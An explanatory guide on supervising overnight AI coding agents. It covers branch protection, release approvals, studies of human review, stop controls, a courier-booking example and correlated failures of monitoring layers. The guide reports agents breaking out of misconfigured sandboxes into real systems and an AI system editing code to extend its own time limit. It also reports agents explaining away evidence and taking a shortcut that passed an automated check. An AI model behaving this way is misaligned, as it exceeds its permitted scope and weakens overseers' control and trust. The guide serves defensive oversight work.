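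The rule may also be set for the wrong branch. GitHub applies it to branches whose names match a pattern, so a rule for "master" doesn't protect the main version of a project that keeps it in "main". If several branch protection rules match the same branch, only one applies, and GitHub says it can be difficult to know which.

A skipped test can count as a pass. According to GitHub's troubleshooting guide, a job skipped by a condition reports "Success", whereas a whole workflow skipped by a filter stays pending and blocks the merge. Suppose a team runs its slow database tests only when certain files change. If it leaves a file off that list, an untested change to that file can look fully tested. CircleCI, which runs automated tests, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes but decided not to report them at all, partly to prevent people from bypassing required checks (*Status Checks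 for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*).

GitHub's Free plan includes branch protection only for public repositories. Private ones need a paid plan, so a developer who makes a public project private should check that its protection still works.

Trying to push a harmless change to main from the agent's account would reveal most of these mistakes, but finding a skipped test requires submitting a change that the test should reject.

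### What branch protection doesn't cover

Branch protection has no effect on databases or cloud services. An agent with a cloud credential can delete live data, as happened at PocketOS, even while all its code waits for review.

Review also comes too late for anything the agent makes public. Other people's systems may install a package soon after the agent publishes it, as they did with the one from Claude Mythos 5. A pull request in a public repository is visible as soon as the agent opens it, so a customer's name or a password in the description is exposed before anyone reviews it. Closing the pull request afterwards may be too late, as it was with the one from OpenAI's long-running model.

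### Approval before a release

GitHub's matching control for releases is the protected environment, a named destination such as "production" with its own rules and secrets. When a workflow job refers to that environment, GitHub can hold the job until a reviewer approves it. GitHub allows up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one has to approve. It can also be set to prevent whoever started the release from approving it.

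As GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains, the job can read the environment's secrets only after approval. If the team stores the live server's password there, an edited workflow on the agent's branch can't read it until someone approves the job, which closes the most dangerous gap in the example. But approval doesn't protect the password if the team also leaves a copy among the repository's general secrets.

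Many small companies can't use required reviewers to control releases of private code, because GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans offer that feature only for public repositories. A company on the Pro or Team plan can still limit a private project's environment to releases from the main branch. Since main changes only after an approved pull request, a person will have approved the code, though not the timing of its release.

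### How GitHub restricts its own agent

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, starts with much tighter limits than the agent in the example. It can push to only one branch, either a new one or the branch of the pull request where someone called on it. It can't run Git commands directly, so it couldn't delete a colleague's branch. It can open draft pull requests, but it can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. GitHub also stops the person who requested the work from approving it, so a required approval has to come from someone else. For scheduled runs, GitHub treats whoever created the schedule as the requester.

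Copilot can still weaken a test or edit a workflow on its own branch. By default, though, workflows don't run on its changes until someone with write access approves the run. Administrators can remove this step, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

These limits come with GitHub's service. An agent that someone starts on their own computer can do whatever the login it uses allows.

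A required approval also no longer has to come from a person. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's automated review count as one, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that the tool could automatically review pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent. A team that turns on AI approval should exclude tests and workflow files from it.

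Anthropic's review tool comments on pull requests but leaves approval to a person. OpenAI describes a team where agents do almost all of the reviewing and engineers aren't required to review pull requests.

### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to relying on pull requests is that agents write code faster than people can read it. GitHub recorded 7.4 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, five times as many as a year earlier, according to El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026). Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Before it introduced AI review, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, though some of the rest may have needed none.

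In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and the paper's counts imply that only 16% had a review from a person. But the gap in human review rates between agents' and people's pull requests nearly disappears in projects that had both, where people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. However, about 26% of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on people's work. The records miss anyone who read a change and merged it without leaving a review.

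More recently, people seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work without reviewing it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026.

However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if these reviews count as independent, and less if they don't. Such reviews are a weak safeguard against configuration errors, because a developer who believes that a setting points to a test database will probably still believe it when they review the agent's code.

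Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines dropped by 22% over the reviewers' whole experience. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

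More approvals and fewer comments look like approval fatigue, but they would also be reasonable if the agents had improved, which they may have. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they could not rule out improvement. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern but uses the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

In infrastructure code, by contrast, reviewers did not approve everything agents wrote. This code defines servers, networks and databases, as Terraform files do, so a mistake in it can be a serious configuration error. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared about 38,600 agent pull requests with 199,343 human ones, and separated agents whose involvement was disclosed from "silent" ones. Within the same project, and after adjusting for size and other factors, the merge rate was 4 percentage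 points lower for silent agents than for people, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents. Without those controls, projects merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of human ones, which on its own could suggest careless approval. Reviewers did have much more to read from agents, because the median pull request changed 302 lines if it came from a silent agent and 247 if it came from a disclosed one, compared with 71 for a human.

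None of these studies measured how many dangerous changes reviewers missed. Measuring that would take an experiment like Anthropic's, but with faults planted in pull requests instead of planted commands.

### Reducing the load on reviewers

AI reviewers can help catch bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

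The AI reviewers did much worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They also missed more in large changes, and some trusted misleading descriptions. These weaknesses matter because agents' pull requests are often large and the agent usually writes the description itself. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews helped experts find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. AI review is therefore useful alongside human review, but is a poor replacement for it where a missed fault would do serious harm.

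The agent can also make its work easier to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they were more willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks. The practitioners also wanted someone to answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. An agent can limit its changes and document its tests overnight, but a person has to take responsibility for the merged code.

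Whoever schedules an agent's runs controls how many pull requests arrive. If the agent runs 25 times a day and each run opens a pull request that takes 15 minutes to read, review will take more than six hours a day. Someone with one hour a day for review can keep up with at most four runs a day.

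## How should an unattended run be supervised?

A sleeping engineer can't correct an agent, so most of the supervision of an overnight run has to happen before it starts. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, calls this early work steering and distinguishes it from monitoring during the run and auditing afterwards. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, and they argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know how the system may fail, can see what it is doing and have some control over it.

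### Before the run

The person who starts the run should write down its scope, including which systems the agent may use, what it may do there and what it must leave alone. The agent's credentials determine only what it is able to change. A task such as "update the payment code" leaves unclear whether the agent may also edit the security settings in the same repository.

The next step is to list the actions that nobody could undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends sorting actions by type, such as reading, local edits, messages to outsiders and payments. For each type, the team decides what permission the agent needs, where it must pause and how to repair a mistake. This is more useful than giving the agent a single level of autonomy, because the same agent may do both trivial and serious things in one night. The team should judge whether an action is reversible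 by its consequences. Restoring an old file is easy, but it doesn't withdraw a release that customers have already downloaded.

Shortly before the run, someone should test the limits from the agent's position by trying actions that ought to fail.

The task also has to be possible within its scope, because agents that get stuck tend to look for other ways to finish. For a coding job, a person can watch a short trial to confirm that the tests run in the sandbox and that the agent can download the packages it needs. The agent should also have a working command for reporting that it can't finish.

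Finally, somebody has to be responsible for answering alerts. Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials and inspect its records, and to give those people enough time for the job. Assigning people to be on call isn't sufficient, since OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the June alert and let the run continue. If an agent appears to be outside its scope, staff should by default pause it before investigating.

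Anthropic had a similar problem with warnings about its training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. A smaller team could require a written reason before anyone restarts a paused run.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluation partners

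Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most specific published example of such preparation among the sources here. It describes rules for outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic wrote the rules after its agents broke into real systems, and admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

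| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model's own service, keep the keys for that service outside it, and verify the setup before every evaluation | An open internet connection that nobody had noticed made the incidents possible |
| Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access | An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, which give the model many chances to find a flaw |
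| Confirm that the task is solvable | Agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible |
| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, as instructions | Anthropic's false statement that Claude had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real |
| Run a monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person and ends the run if the model leaves that scope | Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests |

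Prohibiting an action is safer than telling an agent that its environment prevents it, because a configuration error can make that description false. If someone has left the internet connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a correct instruction, but a model that trusts "You do not have internet access" may conclude that a real website is part of a simulation. Similarly, in ordinary work, "do not change the live database" is safer than "you are connected to the test database". A team can also tell the agent to stop and report if it finds that it can reach the live database, which gives it a reason to report a configuration error instead of explaining it away.

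When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope. The rules don't cover customers who use Anthropic's models with the normal safeguards.

Anthropic gives no figures on how much the rules reduce harm. But when it checked recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. Asking a model to attack its own sandbox is probably excessive for a routine coding job, but checking the prompt's wording and confirming that the task is possible take only minutes, so there is little reason to skip them.

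### During the run

Limits on time, spending and the number of actions restrict the damage from unforeseen faults. Each limit catches different faults. An agent repeating a cheap command will reach its action limit long before it spends much money, while one that rents large servers may run up a huge bill in a few actions. A reasonable starting point for each limit is about twice what a similar attended job used.

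A separate program should enforce these limits from outside the sandbox, so that the agent cannot change them. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

That program should also expect a regular signal that the harness is still running, for example every five minutes. If several signals are missed, it should end the run and alert someone. The signal should include the number of actions, the money spent and the monitor's status, because a crashed monitor otherwise looks the same as one that found nothing wrong. Even a detailed signal shows only that the software is working, and it can arrive on time while the agent deletes the wrong files.

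Long runs also need two kinds of checkpoint. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the word for points where the software pauses for a person's permission or advice. Programmers also use it for a saved state that they can return to. During an overnight run, saving the work every hour limits the loss from a bad edit to about an hour of progress, and a pause can prevent an action that restoring a saved state wouldn't undo. While one step waits for an answer, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

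A stop control has to work even if the agent ignores instructions to stop. In a case study on OpenClaw, Singapore's IMDA recommends placing stop controls in a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, because the agent may have started other agents or rented servers that keep running. A complete stop also cuts the network connection, revokes the agent's credentials and shuts down everything it started or rented.

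An abrupt stop can do harm, for example by leaving a database with half its records in a new format. The team should find out beforehand which steps it can't safely interrupt, and keep those steps short. It should also test the stop during the attended trial. Some problems need a milder response, so the same controls might first slow the agent down or remove its access to one system.

### When to interrupt a person

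Shi and DiFranzo recommend human attention before changes that are difficult to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the person who delegated the work. A rough formula shows how these criteria fit together. Interrupting someone is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and C is the cost of the interruption. Uncertainty raises p. An action that reaches more systems or people, or that nobody can reverse, raises L.

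Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong. If undoing the mistake would cost $20, the expected loss is 20 cents and the agent should carry on. If the mistake would destroy $50,000 worth of data, the expected loss is $500, which justifies an interruption. Rough estimates are often enough to tell the two cases apart. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to the chance of error, because an agent that has misunderstood its environment may be confidently wrong.

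The formula doesn't always justify waking someone. If the action can wait, the software can hold it until morning, when the person will be more alert and can look at the surrounding work. An immediate alert makes sense when harm is already happening or waiting would cause serious problems. For example, deleting an old customer archive can wait, but an agent that has started sending customers the wrong invoices needs to stop at once, and someone should find out why.

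Shi and DiFranzo add that the request should show the remaining alternatives as well as the exact effect of the action.

### After the run

A reviewer can't read everything an unattended run produces. In one example that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An overnight run can produce far more. The reviewer should begin with the irreversible actions on the original list, the requests that the software refused, and anything the agent did outside the sandbox.

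These records have to come from logs that the agent cannot edit. Records from other systems provide another check. A cloud provider's bill, for example, may list a server that is missing from the agent's log.

An agent can also reach a correct result by a bad method. At the biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies when a light was on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automated check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps. When the method matters, a reviewer should therefore examine some of the steps even if the result looks right. Passi and Singh do not accept the agent's own account of its reasoning as a substitute for this review.

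The credentials should expire when the run ends. Someone should also close any open sessions, delete temporary servers and scheduled tasks, and try the old credentials to confirm they no longer work.

### An overnight run with one wrong setting

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to replace an outdated library in its order-processing code between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The agent works in a sandbox on its own branch. The shop's automated tests book deliveries with a courier company, which provides a practice account, where bookings do nothing, and a live account, where each booking costs $8 and sends a van the next morning.

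At 9 p.m. the engineer writes that the agent may change the order-processing code on this branch, but must not book real deliveries or edit other projects. A short trial confirms that the tests run. The engineer limits the run to eight hours, 3,000 actions and $100 of model use, and arranges for a colleague to answer alerts. A program outside the sandbox will end the run if it receives no signal for 15 minutes.

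A saved profile tells the tests which courier account to use. It selects the live account, though the engineer believes it selects the practice one. The network rules and the monitor's list of trusted systems both come from this profile, so they also allow the live account. Starting at 10:15 p.m., the agent runs the tests every 15 minutes, and each run books 12 deliveries.

| Layer | Does it catch the error? | Real bookings by then |
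|---|---|---|
| Trial booking before the run, checked on the live account | Yes, at 9:40 p.m. | 1 |
| Network rules | No, because they allow the live account | – |
| AI monitor | Probably not, because its list describes the account as a practice one | – |
| Regular sign of life | No, because the software is working normally | – |
| Booking limit at the courier | Yes, at 10:45 p.m. | 30 |
| Eight-hour time limit | No, but it ends the run at 6 a.m. | 372 |
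| Review of the code | No, because the agent didn't change the profile | – |
| Comparison with the courier's records | Yes, the next morning | 372 |

The trial booking is the best check. The engineer makes one booking from the sandbox, then logs in to the live account from another computer. If the booking appears there, the engineer cancels it and corrects the profile before the run begins.

If the engineer skips this check, the courier's booking limit is the next safeguard. The shop rarely books deliveries at night, so it has asked the courier to accept no more than 30 bookings between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. and to send an alert if it refuses one. The agent makes 24 bookings in its first two test runs and reaches the limit during the third. The alert stops the run, and the colleague cancels all 30 bookings before the vans leave, which saves $240.

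Without the limit, the agent would complete 31 test runs and make 372 bookings, costing $2,976. Someone who checked the courier's records before the vans left could still easily reverse the damage, but a reviewer who starts work at 9 a.m. would be too late.

The agent might also notice the mistake itself, for instance if the courier's replies contain real collection times, and the instruction not to book real deliveries would then give it a reason to stop. The engineer shouldn't count on this, because several agents in Anthropic's incidents explained away similar evidence.

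### Why layers fail together

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this comparison to AI. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Adding layers therefore helps much less if they all fail in the same way.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, they both miss the same action 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose they also share an assumption about the system, and both always fail when it is wrong. If q is the chance that the assumption is wrong, and m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates when it is right, the chance that both layers miss is

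P = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂

With q at 2%, P is about 3%, three times the earlier figure. A third layer that relies on the same assumption would lower P only to about 2.1%. Adding more such layers could not bring P below 2%, but checking the assumption could.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks fail together, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If the judges' errors were independent, both would have missed only about 1.1%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% when paired with one AI judge, close to the rate expected if their errors were independent. These figures count an action referred to a person as caught.

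Improving one layer didn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by 20% on a stricter count. But the new rules caught nothing that the original rules and three AI judges had all missed. A team that tests each layer separately could mistake the lower miss rate for better protection.

The results don't establish that fixed rules and an AI judge are always a good pair. No attacker tried to evade the checks, and the rules alone missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in one set of unfamiliar cases. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the judges' overlap came from shared weaknesses and how much from some cases being hard. People's mistakes overlap too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would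 have if their failures were independent.

Layers that use different technologies can also fail together. In the courier example, the network rules and the AI monitor worked in different ways, but both failed because they relied on the same saved profile. The booking limit worked because the courier counted the real bookings itself. For each layer, a team should ask where its information comes from and whether one wrong setting could make several layers fail at once.

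Suppliers' public descriptions often don't answer these questions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, but only six made clear where the agent must pause, four how independent its checker is, and two how to recover from a mistake. One person did most of the classification, the researchers didn't choose a representative sample, and the systems may have safeguards that the sources omit. Still, a company choosing an agent should ask about these points directly.

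### Does every consequential action need a person?

Few people defend requiring approval for every small step. The disagreement is about whether a person should approve consequential actions, such as deleting live data or moving money. The guidance from CISA and IMDA calls for human approval of such actions. Passi and Singh also defend some friction, because reviews and approvals give people a chance to catch a mistake before it spreads.

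The opposing view is that a required click creates the appearance of control without adding much safety. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers supports this view. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Anthropic's experiment tested people who saw many routine prompts, so it is weak evidence about someone who receives two well-explained requests a night. But official guidance that calls for human approval doesn't establish that people will review requests well, even when they are rare.

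A randomised trial could settle much of this. Researchers would assign comparable runs to human approval of consequential actions, an automated check, or both. They would count incidents of serious harm that the user hadn't requested, as well as delays, abandoned jobs and attempts to bypass the controls.

Such a trial would have to be large. If one run in 1,000 caused serious harm under one method and one in 2,000 under another, detecting the difference reliably would take about 47,000 runs in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions would require far fewer runs, provided the imitations were as rare and as hard to recognise as real ones. Shi and DiFranzo propose experiments that vary the timing and content of checkpoints and measure how well people understand requests, how many errors they catch and how tired they become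 of approving.

Until that evidence exists, it is safer to require human approval for the few actions that are both irreversible and far-reaching, and to have an independent automated check examine them too. Requiring approval for reversible work inside a sandbox takes time and attention for little benefit.

### Giving agents more freedom

A team can extend unattended runs gradually. Zhu and Cai suggest widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that its authority has firm limits, that people can detect failures and recover from them, and that human control suits the risk. They call this "justified delegation" and describe it as a rule of thumb, not a certified score. A team might start with one-hour runs and move to overnight ones after showing that the alerts, stop mechanism and backups work. Ten successful runs show that the agent can do the job, but they don't test those safeguards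 if nothing went wrong.

Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and those that use them to share responsibility, because users often take the blame for failures they had no means to prevent. Builders should make it easy to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Companies that buy agents should insist on access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent review after an incident. They need to agree on these terms before buying, since a supplier has less reason to offer them once something has gone wrong.

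People affected by an agent's actions may also need a way to challenge them. If an agent changes a customer's booking, the customer may not know an agent was involved and cannot inspect its logs. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each consequential action an identifier, so that the customer can report the action and a named organisation can correct it. Only one of their 63 sources clearly described a way to challenge an action.

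### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated results, override the system's output and halt it in a safe state. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

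According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

According to the European Commission, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

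Many unattended agents may never fall under the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applications probably would be high-risk, but the shop's overnight coding agent probably would not, even though it could cause a costly failure. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely on their own.
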